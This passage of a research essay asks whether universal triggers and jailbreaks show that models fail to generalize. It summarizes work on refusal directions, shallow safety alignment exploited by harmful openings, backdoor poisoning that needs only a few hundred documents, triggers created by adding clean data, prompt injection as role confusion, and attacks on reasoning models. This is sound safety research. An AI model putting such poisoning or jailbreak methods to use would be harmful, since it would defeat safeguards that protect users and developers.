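Unlike these signals, refusal has no marker that tells the model when to refuse, so the model has to work that out from the request. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the clearest internal sign of harmful content appears at the tokens that open the assistant's turn, even when researchers insert them partway through a reply, and that the sign is much weaker at the last token of the reply's own text. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) studied models that had become less safe while learning to imitate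 another model. Removing different tokens from the prompt template changed how unsafe these models were, but no single token accounted for the loss of safety.

### Why training favors a rule without context

Suppose a model must learn two flags, one asking for reasoning (t = +1) and one for a direct answer (t = −1). Let its score for reasoning be

score = u · t + wⱼ

where u is the weight of the flag and wⱼ is a separate weight for context j, such as one particular mathematics problem. The model reasons if the score is positive. Every context appears once with each flag, and all the weights start at zero.

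In each context, one example pushes wⱼ up and the other pushes it down by the same amount, so wⱼ stays at zero. Both examples push u up, so with 1,000 contexts, u gets 2,000 upward pushes at every step of gradient descent, and the model learns to follow the flag alone. Increasing u always lowers the loss slightly, so the data doesn't limit how strongly the flag can affect the score.

The developers want a flag to work this way, but it also makes triggers possible. Anything else that changes the internal state in the same way as the flag would change the model's behavior in all 1,000 contexts, because the context weights are zero and cannot offset it.

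The pushes on wⱼ cancel only because each context appears with both flags. If one flag came only with mathematics and the other only with poems, the topic would predict the right response just as well. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with system and user roles. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 examples in which the system message set a task and the user's message was text to process that could also be read as an instruction. The model became better at resisting users who tried to override the system message. But its output hardly changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the two messages, because it had learned to recognize instructions by the type of task rather than by role.

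Adding examples with the message contents swapped, in which the right response still followed the system message, raised the share of attempts to extract the system message that the model withstood from 33% to 96% on one test set. The model still relied on a second shortcut, giving the most authority to whatever came closest to the beginning of the text. A model may therefore learn to rely on something that merely accompanies the marker developers intended as a control signal.

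### An internal direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. For each model, they averaged the internal states at the template tokens just before the reply, separately for harmful and harmless instructions. The difference between the two averages is the refusal direction, and a single number measures how far any state lies along it.

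Adding this direction to the internal state made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Suppressing the direction made the models comply with harmful instructions, while scores on most general tests barely changed. Changing this one component of the internal state thus affected responses to requests on many subjects, as a control signal should. Arditi and colleagues caution that the direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself.

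*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in different languages, summarizes 2025 work that found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the request and a separate one for refusal at the template tokens after it. A model may therefore still represent a request as harmful even when a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal.

Refusal also involves more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for sets of perpendicular directions b₁ to bₙ such that every combination

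λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

controls refusal. Such a set of combinations is called a cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from three families.

Two perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers can mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues suppressed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other also became weaker in later layers. They therefore looked for directions where suppressing one leaves the strength of the others unchanged in every layer, and found several that still affected refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing more of them together had a larger effect, which suggests that they belong to partly separate mechanisms.

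In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) suggest how to reconcile these results with the single direction. They computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet whichever direction was added, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose in almost the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing information.

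Suppressing the safety direction gave a less uniform result, as models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete or unsupported requests. Although a single direction is enough to produce a refusal, refusals don't all depend on the same one. A trigger that acts on the safety direction should therefore work across many harmful requests but have less effect on other refusals.

### Safety in the first few words

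Training can also make the first words of a reply act as a control signal for the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained models with the original models before this training. They gave both the same harmful requests and harmful answers, and measured at each position how much the predictions for the next token differed:

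D = Σ p(w) · log( p(w) / q(w) )

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, p is the safety-trained model's probability and q is the original model's. If the two models agree, D is zero.

Let D be the KL divergence, in nats, of the safety-trained model's next-token probabilities from the original model's. Suppose an answer can open only with a refusal or an agreement. If safety training raises the probability of a refusal from 10% to 98%, D is 2.16. If, later in the answer, it raises the probability of one of two possible words from 45% to 50%, D is only 0.005. In the Llama 2 and Gemma models that Qi and colleagues tested, D was much larger at the first few tokens than later in the answer.

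The opening words of a reply strongly affect the rest of it, even in models without safety training. The original Llama 2 7B gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when its reply had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the original Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The models had evidently learned from ordinary text that compliance doesn't usually follow such an opening.

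Safety training can succeed by changing little more than the opening of a response. People who write example responses have no natural reason to start with harmful content and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely teaches it to recover from one. When Qi and colleagues supplied increasingly long harmful openings, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50%.

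Training can reduce this weakness. Qi and colleagues made models more robust by training them on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the training procedure instead. Its measure of how strongly training suppressed the text rose from 3.3 to 9.0 between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe responses, averaged over three models.

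If a few opening words largely determine the reply, a trigger only has to influence the choice of those words, which is similar for every harmful request. But the attention study of suffixes showed that the first word doesn't explain everything.

### Triggers that someone planted

A planted trigger, or backdoor, works because someone put matching examples into the training data. Since the cause is known, backdoors show how easily a model learns to treat an arbitrary string as a control signal.

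Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents of ordinary text followed by a trigger and then gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but none did with 100.

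The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but poisoning it didn't take more documents. At the standard amount of training, 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found the same when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present.

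Strings that looked similar to the trigger mostly had no effect, both in the fine-tuning experiments and in others where the trigger made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch.

A planted trigger can take over an intended control. In *BoT*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained five reasoning models to skip their reasoning passage when a certain phrase appeared. The models did so more than 90% of the time, whereas a plain instruction to answer without thinking had no effect on four of them.

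### Clean examples that create a trigger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that a model trained on examples with a planted trigger may learn the trigger only after someone adds clean examples that lack it.

Earlier research had found that a model can pick up a trait from another copy's outputs even when the outputs don't visibly contain it. In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When they fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered ordinary questions in German. They then added 100,000 lists to the training data that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The model trained on the combined data answered in German 72.0% of the time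 when the question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name or none.

The table compares this result with three others. Each figure is the share of test inputs containing the trigger that produced the planted behavior.

| Planted behavior | Trigger | Poisoned examples alone | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | The name Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century | The name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
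| Labeling other digits as 7 | A white patch in one corner | 9.8% | 60.5% |
| Misaligned answers | An instruction to satisfy the grader | 6.7% | 15.7% |

In the second case, the poisoned examples were outdated bird names and the clean ones were names still in use. In the third, an image network was trained on patched digits 0 to 4 labeled 7, and Clarke and colleagues tested it on patched digits 5, 6, 8 and 9. In the fourth, the poisoned examples were answers that exploited flaws in how a task was graded. The untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time under the same instruction, so this effect is the weakest of the four.

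Longer training doesn't explain the German result. The model never answered in German when trained for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone, and 20 times as many poisoned lists raised the rate of German answers to at most 4.0%. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the rate was 0%.

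### How contrast teaches a model to depend on a string

If every poisoned example contains both a number task and the name Michael, two rules fit the examples equally well: "be a model that answers in German when continuing numbers" and "be a model that answers in German when Michael is present". The model can learn the first rule with a small change to its weights, because the task fills most of the prompt while the name is one word. The first rule has no effect on ordinary questions because they contain no number task. Clean number lists without the German trait contradict the first rule but not the second.

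Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model. The share of the trait that appears when an ordinary question contains the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and a is much smaller than c.

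For the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03 with 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples reduces the last term from 30 to about 0.015 and raises L to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 0.03.

The formula may also explain why the amount of clean data made so little difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments. With plenty of contrast, the last term is close to zero and L depends only on the number of poisoned examples. Their poisoned documents contained ordinary text before the trigger, and nearly all the other training text was ordinary too. Their fine-tuning data contained equal numbers of harmful requests with and without a trigger, and those without one ended in refusals. The connection is an inference, because Clarke and colleagues built the formula for their own fine-tuning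 experiments. The formula also doesn't explain why Gemma 3 4B learned the German trigger from about 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

Qwen3's reasoning flags and the exchanged messages of Wang and colleagues both rely on a contrast in which the context stays similar while the signal and the right response change together, so the signal is the best explanation of the response. Models can therefore learn to obey intended and planted signals in the same way.

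### Do other triggers use the same signals?

The hypothesis predicts that triggers nobody planted act on the same internal states as intended signals. Arditi and colleagues checked this for one string that works on many requests to Qwen 1.8B Chat. Across 128 harmful instructions, the model's internal state just before the reply pointed strongly in the refusal direction, even when they added random text of the same length as the trigger. When they added the trigger instead, the state was similar to the one for harmless instructions. The correlations that Ball and colleagues found across thousands of suffixes also support the prediction.

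This is weaker support than it seems, because if refusal depends on a certain internal state, any string that prevents refusal has to change that state, regardless of why it works. A more demanding test would compare the trigger's effect with that of the intended signal.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) put identical web text inside different role markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from a model's internal state. Because the text was the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening in which the model, gpt-oss-20b, had reasoned before answering. The classifier gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% when the markers were removed and 85% when markers assigned the whole conversation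 to the user.

Ordinary text can thus put a model in nearly the same state as a marker does. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) adds evidence that the state matters more than the marker. In some chat models, a few internal coordinates identify a message as the model's own, and setting them in a user's message makes the model claim it as its own. The automated judge that mostly accepted worthless answers containing chat markers or role names also fits the hypothesis. But all these cases involve markers or text that resembles what normally follows them, whereas many jailbreak strings are unintelligible.

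Experiments with planted triggers give mixed evidence about whether models also respond to similar wording. Strings similar to the triggers used by Souly and colleagues mostly failed to activate the planted behavior. But in Clarke and colleagues' misalignment experiment, an instruction similar to the planted one, but absent from training, raised the rate of misaligned answers to 9.5%, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model.

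A rival view is that unintelligible triggers exploit accidents of the embedding space, the vectors that represent tokens inside a model. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different strings of 20 tokens, and training covers almost none of them. Some may happen to push the model's internal state the way an attacker wants, without resembling any signal that the model has learned. This would explain why many triggers look like nonsense and why they often fail on other models. But the failures on other models don't settle the question, because a trigger that imitates one model's learned signals could also fail on a model with different templates and safety training.

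The two views may explain different steps. Training would explain why one internal state affects the response to so many requests, and accidents of the embedding space would explain which nonsense strings produce that state.

Universal triggers, strings that change a model's behavior in the same way on many inputs, may be possible because models learn to obey control signals, or they may arise by accident. One could test this by training two copies of a model on the same questions and teaching only one of them to answer in German when it sees a harmless flag. If universal triggers depend on learned signals, strings other than the flag should be more likely to make that copy answer in German across many inputs. If accidents are enough, the two copies should be about equally vulnerable to such strings.

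## Does a string that works everywhere show that a model did not generalize?

A universal trigger can look like proof that a model never learned its task. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The string carries no information about the right answer.
2. The model's output follows the string on most inputs.
3. A model that relied on the right features would not follow it.
4. So the model's ordinary successes rest on something shallower.

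Each premise is false for some triggers. Even when all three hold, they describe how the model behaves when the string is present, but the conclusion is about inputs without it.

### When an irrelevant word is evidence

Researchers can exclude strings that change the right answer, but they can't as easily rule out that a word is statistical evidence about the label even when it doesn't change the meaning.

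In the invented dataset of 3,000 sentence pairs, 27 of the 30 hypotheses with "nobody" were contradictions. If the other three are split evenly between the remaining two labels, the word is 18 times as common in contradictions as in entailed sentences. If a reader of one pair first thinks entailment is nine times as likely as contradiction, and then treats the word as independent evidence, the odds become 18 to 9 in favor of contradiction. That reader should switch to contradiction, but one who first thought entailment was 100 times as likely should not.

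A model that gave "nobody" the right weight would therefore follow it on difficult pairs and ignore it on easy ones. One of the models that Wallace and colleagues attacked followed it on more than 99% of the entailment pairs, which must have included many easy ones, so that model probably gave the word too much weight. Nonsense strings that never occur in the training data give a model even less reason to follow them.

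The second premise requires more than a high success rate, because some universal perturbations cause errors without determining which answer the model gives. The argument applies only when the string dominates the output on inputs outside the base set.

### Knowledge that a model fails to show

The third premise does not hold in general. Frei and colleagues proved that some simple networks use reliable features and generalize, yet still have a universal weakness. The premise could still be useful for judging larger models. Psychologists have long faced a similar problem when they infer from a failure what a child or an animal knows.

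*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does) to machines. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they look longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. Firestone concludes that babies know objects fall and merely lack motor control. Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm that knowledge is missing. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language, and he learned some words but never the grammar.

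Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people machine limitations, or adapting the task to each. Two experiments show how this can change the interpretation of an adversarial failure:

- Elsayed and colleagues computed perturbations that had to fool several networks looking through a model of the human retina. The change that turned a cat into a dog for these networks added features that also looked doglike to people, who called the image a dog when they saw it briefly.
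- Zhou and Firestone showed people meaningless patterns that networks had confidently labeled as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. When people had to choose from the networks' own labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

The restriction on answers also matters for triggers. A model limited to entailment, neutral and contradiction cannot label a sentence beginning with "championship" as nonsense, so a fair comparison would give people the same altered sentences and the same three labels. Limited eyesight, however, cannot explain why people resist a text trigger, because they can read it. Agreeing with a network more often than chance is also a much weaker effect than following one word on nearly every input.

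Firestone suggests that an attack may affect people more if it is more general, meaning that it fools many systems under many conditions. This suggestion is about transfer, and it doesn't show that people would respond to one pattern across thousands of images.

Some failures remain after a fair comparison. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one problem of this kind, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Neither eyesight nor a restricted choice of answers explains this, so Firestone accepts it as a real lack of competence. These networks failed on ordinary test images, whereas a model with a universal trigger usually succeeds until someone adds the string.

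The defense can go too far, as one of Firestone's own examples shows. Image networks tend to classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, but Geirhos and colleagues made them rely on shape by training them on images whose texture gave no clue to the object. The experiment shows only that such networks can learn to use shape, but Firestone concludes that they could have used it all along. English speakers can learn Mandarin too, but, as Firestone rightly says, they lack that knowledge until they learn it.

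A network's weights both store what it has learned and produce its answers, so an obstacle is harder to tell apart from a failure to learn than it is with a baby's muscles. A practical test is whether the model gives the right answer again without any change to its weights. Damping a few of a suffix's contributions restored most refusals with the weights unchanged, so those models had not lost the ability to refuse.

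*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) also uses the distinction between competence and performance to ask how to compare language models fairly with people. According to the blog post *Performance and Competence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objects to the opposite inference, from success to competence. He argues that a person who performs one sophisticated task can probably do many others, but that this doesn't hold for machines. If he is right, a good test score doesn't establish that a model has the knowledge that a trigger supposedly blocks. Establishing that takes separate evidence, such as accuracy on ordinary inputs where the shallow cue points to the wrong answer.

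### Patterns created by processing

The argument also assumes that a model uses either the right features or something shallower. Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, adds the possibility that it uses artefacts, which are systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. An artefact is neither random noise nor a property of the thing being measured.

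One example is the Gibbs phenomenon. Engineers can add up smooth waves to approximate a signal that jumps from one level to another. Next to the jump, the sum rises above the true level. Adding more waves makes this overshoot narrower but never removes it. The overshoot is a reliable sign of where the jump is, but it makes the signal look higher than it is.

A network might respond to a universal pattern because its layers exaggerate a real regularity in photographs. This exaggeration would help on ordinary images but mislead the network when someone adds the pattern directly. In that case, the network would have neither memorized noise nor learned a simple wrong rule.

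Buckner also asks why the features that people notice should count as the right ones. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before a certain time or blue after it. Until that time, every green emerald is also grue, so observations alone do not explain why people should predict that emeralds will stay green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has shaped people to notice features that are useful for prediction. But it may have left people unable to notice others. Some animals see real color contrasts in a bird's feathers that most people cannot.

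This idea weakens the argument less for image classification than it might for physics or biology. People decide what counts as a photograph of a bird, so a change they cannot see doesn't alter the right label, whatever causes the network's response. Buckner accepts that whether an artefact is harmful depends on the purpose. The idea explains how the error could arise without a shallow rule, but the answer is still wrong.

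To tell artefacts from patterns in the data, Buckner recommends triangulation, which means applying several methods to the same data and trusting what they all find. "Nobody" passes this test fairly well, because it caused errors in a model that Wallace and colleagues had not used in their search, and word counts independently link it to contradictions. Jailbreak strings that work on only one model look more like artefacts of that model. Transfer alone is weaker evidence of a pattern in the data, since similar networks may produce the same artefact.

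### Training the weakness away

Even if a flaw lets an irrelevant string change a model's output, the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs may not depend on that flaw. One way to test this is to remove the flaw through further training and measure how much that accuracy drops.

Early attempts to train networks against universal patterns had little success because they used patterns computed in advance. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* notes that these patterns stay fixed, while ordinary adversarial training generates new perturbations as the network changes. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) instead kept one pattern and updated it throughout training. For each batch of images, they adjusted the weights to lower the loss and then adjusted the pattern to raise it. Another version reduces computation by making both adjustments from a single calculation.

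The table shows the accuracy of networks trained on CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 8 out of 255 to each pixel value. Training compute is approximate and relative to ordinary training. "Steps" is the number of adjustments used to compute each input-specific perturbation during training.

| Training | Cost | Ordinary images | Under universal attack | Under strong input-specific attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
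| Ordinary | 1 | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Input-specific, one step | 2 | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| Input-specific, seven steps | 8 | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| Universal | 2 | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |
| Universal, cheaper version | 1 | 93.5% | 86.1% | not given |

Universal training removed nearly all of the universal weakness and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Shafahi and colleagues computed new patterns against each trained network, so the network had not merely learned to ignore one pattern from training. Testing with new attacks matters because the network in the second row was 95.2% accurate under the one-step attack used in its training, but a stronger search reduced its accuracy to zero.

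Training against input-specific perturbations took about four times as much compute as training against universal ones and lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by eight points. The resulting network still misclassified more than half of the images under the strong attack, but universal patterns reduced its accuracy by only about one point.

The repair reduced accuracy on ordinary images more on ImageNet. Universal training lowered AlexNet's from 56.4% to 49.5%, while raising its accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 42.0%.

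Mummadi and colleagues' shared adversarial training computes a new perturbation for each small group of training images. They measured how strong a universal perturbation had to be to make a network misclassify 75% of images. On CIFAR-10, the required change per pixel rose from 14.9 to 22.7 out of 255 with no loss of accuracy, and to 44.1 when accuracy fell from 93.25% to 90%. Ordinary adversarial training did almost as well, with thresholds about 5 lower at the same accuracy. The two methods took the same time. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) describes the shared method as 20 times slower than training without perturbations.

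At these strengths, the patterns are clearly visible and contain parts of what the network wrongly reports. Mummadi and colleagues saw this most clearly in a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, where the pattern looked like the scene it was meant to make the network report. Such a pattern now carries some information about the right answer, so the repair has removed the cases to which the argument applies.

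In the same street-scene experiment, compared with ordinary adversarial training, the shared method protected better against universal patterns but worse against input-specific ones. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that an input-specific perturbation can both add false structure and erase real structure, such as the edge of a window. A universal pattern is fixed before the picture is known, so it can't erase that picture's edges and can only add false structure. The two networks had also trained with perturbations of different sizes, which may account for some of the difference.

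An easy repair suggests that most of a network's accuracy does not require the universal weakness. Ordinary training does little to remove the weakness, because the patterns practically never occur in photographs. But Shafahi and colleagues trained their networks from the start, so their results show that a similarly accurate network without the weakness exists, not that the original network was already using the same features as the new one. The repaired judges leave a similar uncertainty, since fine-tuning may reveal knowledge or add it.

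The difficulty of repairing input-specific failures also does not prove that they have a deeper cause. An adversary who can tailor the perturbation to each input always does at least as much damage as one who must use the same perturbation for every input, so part of the difference in the table follows from the definitions.

### More reasoning with the same weights

Letting a model reason for longer is a more direct test of competence, because the weights stay the same. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. In one set of tests, each prompt contained a mathematics problem and a passage the model was told to ignore. An attacker filled that passage with text meant to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus 1, or the correct answer times 7.

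In most of these tests, attacks succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, and their success rate often fell close to zero. The researchers had not trained the models on the attacks or warned them. The models could evidently solve the problems and follow the instruction, but they often failed when they reasoned only briefly.

For their input-agnostic attack, Zaremba and colleagues used one set of problems to compute internal vectors that didn't correspond to any words, then tested them on other problems. More reasoning helped the model resist in nearly every case. But with enough vectors, the attack still often worked at the longest reasoning times tested, and when the vectors' size was unlimited, a few were almost certain to succeed. No one can enter such vectors through an ordinary chat window, so this is a harder test than a text trigger.

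More reasoning did not help everywhere:

- When the rules were ambiguous, attackers could rephrase a forbidden request until answering it was arguably allowed. Thinking longer about an unclear rule doesn't settle what it permits.
- Some prompts made a model reason less, which left it more vulnerable. This worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.
- At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of attempts with the longest reasoning than on typical ones. The models seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops.
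- Some attacks failed when the model reasoned very little and at first became more successful as it reasoned more, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to carry out the attacker's instructions.

Human testers also found o1-preview harder to break at higher settings. Forty testers attacked it without knowing which of five settings they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest setting and 22.6 at the highest, and the middle three differed little. When the researchers reused successful prompts at other settings, 36% worked at the lowest and 19% at the highest.

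These results are evidence against inferring that a model lacks knowledge because a trigger works on it, at least where the rules are clear. But longer reasoning does not always help, since one of the automated judges made far more errors on easy problems when it reasoned first.

### The same argument for input-specific failures

Someone could make a parallel argument from input-specific failures. For nearly every input, some small change alters the model's answer but not the right answer, and a model that relied on the right features would not be so fragile. The existence of these small changes is well established. Shafahi and colleagues note that on ImageNet, changing each pixel by 2 out of 255 is often enough to mislead a network considerably, whereas universal patterns typically require changes of 10 out of 255.

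The second part is weaker than it is for universal perturbations, because even a nearly perfect model can have an error close to almost every input. Suppose each input consists of 10,000 independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a typical input has a length of about 100. Two models are each right on 99.9% of inputs. One is wrong on every input beyond a flat boundary, and the other on every input outside a large sphere. The table shows the share of inputs that a shift of length 5 can move into each model's region of errors.

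| Where the model errs | Each input has its own shift | All inputs have the same shift |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond a flat boundary | 97% | 97% |
| Outside a sphere | over 99.9% | about 0.2% |

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about normal distributions, shows that no arrangement of the errors could reduce the first column below 97%. Input-specific vulnerability therefore follows from the error rate alone and is almost no evidence of what the model learned. The last column, however, depends on how the errors are arranged. Photographs do not follow a normal distribution, so these figures don't apply to them, but the difference between the two inferences still holds.

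A universal failure is therefore better evidence about the model as a whole, because a small error rate does not guarantee that one exists. Something must also make the errors line up across inputs. That something can be minor, since the model with the flat boundary is right 99.9% of the time and its few errors all lie on one side. A universal failure is strong evidence that the errors have a common cause, but showing that the cause is a shallow rule requires other evidence.

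### Right on average and right every time

Whether a trigger counts against generalization also depends on what "generalize" means. It could mean being right on most new inputs or being reliable on every one. A model can do the first and still fall well short of the second, even when nobody attacks it.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports single-try and consistency scores for models on 544 simple questions about text and images. The questions form 136 families of four. Questions in the same family require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. The single-try score is the chance that one answer is correct. The consistency score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in a row. The paper estimated both scores from six answers per question.

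The five models with the best consistency scores were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their consistency scores averaged only 85.8%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on consistency. If each of its answers had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, it would get all 16 right 0.978¹⁶ = 70% of the time. Its consistency score is higher than that because it tends to get the same questions wrong repeatedly.

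These errors mostly don't look like missing skills. Among the 12 most consistent models, 61% to 85% of the four-question families with any wrong answer had errors on only one question. A model that lacked the skill should usually fail on the others too. The failures are closer to input-specific ones, although different models often failed on the same question. In one family, 15 of the 18 models tested had trouble with the same question.

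Some errors do suggest a shallow rule. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false assumption instead of noticing what had changed. A language model sorted the errors, so this share is approximate.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had made at least one model fail, so the questions are not a random sample of easy tasks. Individual people working without tools answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time, even though the researchers had dropped questions that fewer than three of four people solved. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against comparing machines with an inflated picture of human ability, and requiring models to be perfectly consistent would do that here.

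More reasoning made current models more consistent, which extends the earlier results for o1, although these tests involved no attacker. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score from 63.1% to 80.5%. The score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks. If the pattern also holds under attack, longer reasoning should help more against text triggers than against patterns that distort a model's visual input.

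Even a perfect consistency score would not guarantee that a model is always right. A model that is wrong 17% of the time, independently on each try, has a 5% chance of giving 16 correct answers in a row. The exam also contains no computed triggers, so a model could answer every question correctly and still fail all of them once someone adds an effective trigger string. Such a string would not change the model's average on ordinary questions. It would refute a claim that the model is always right, but so would a single input-specific failure.
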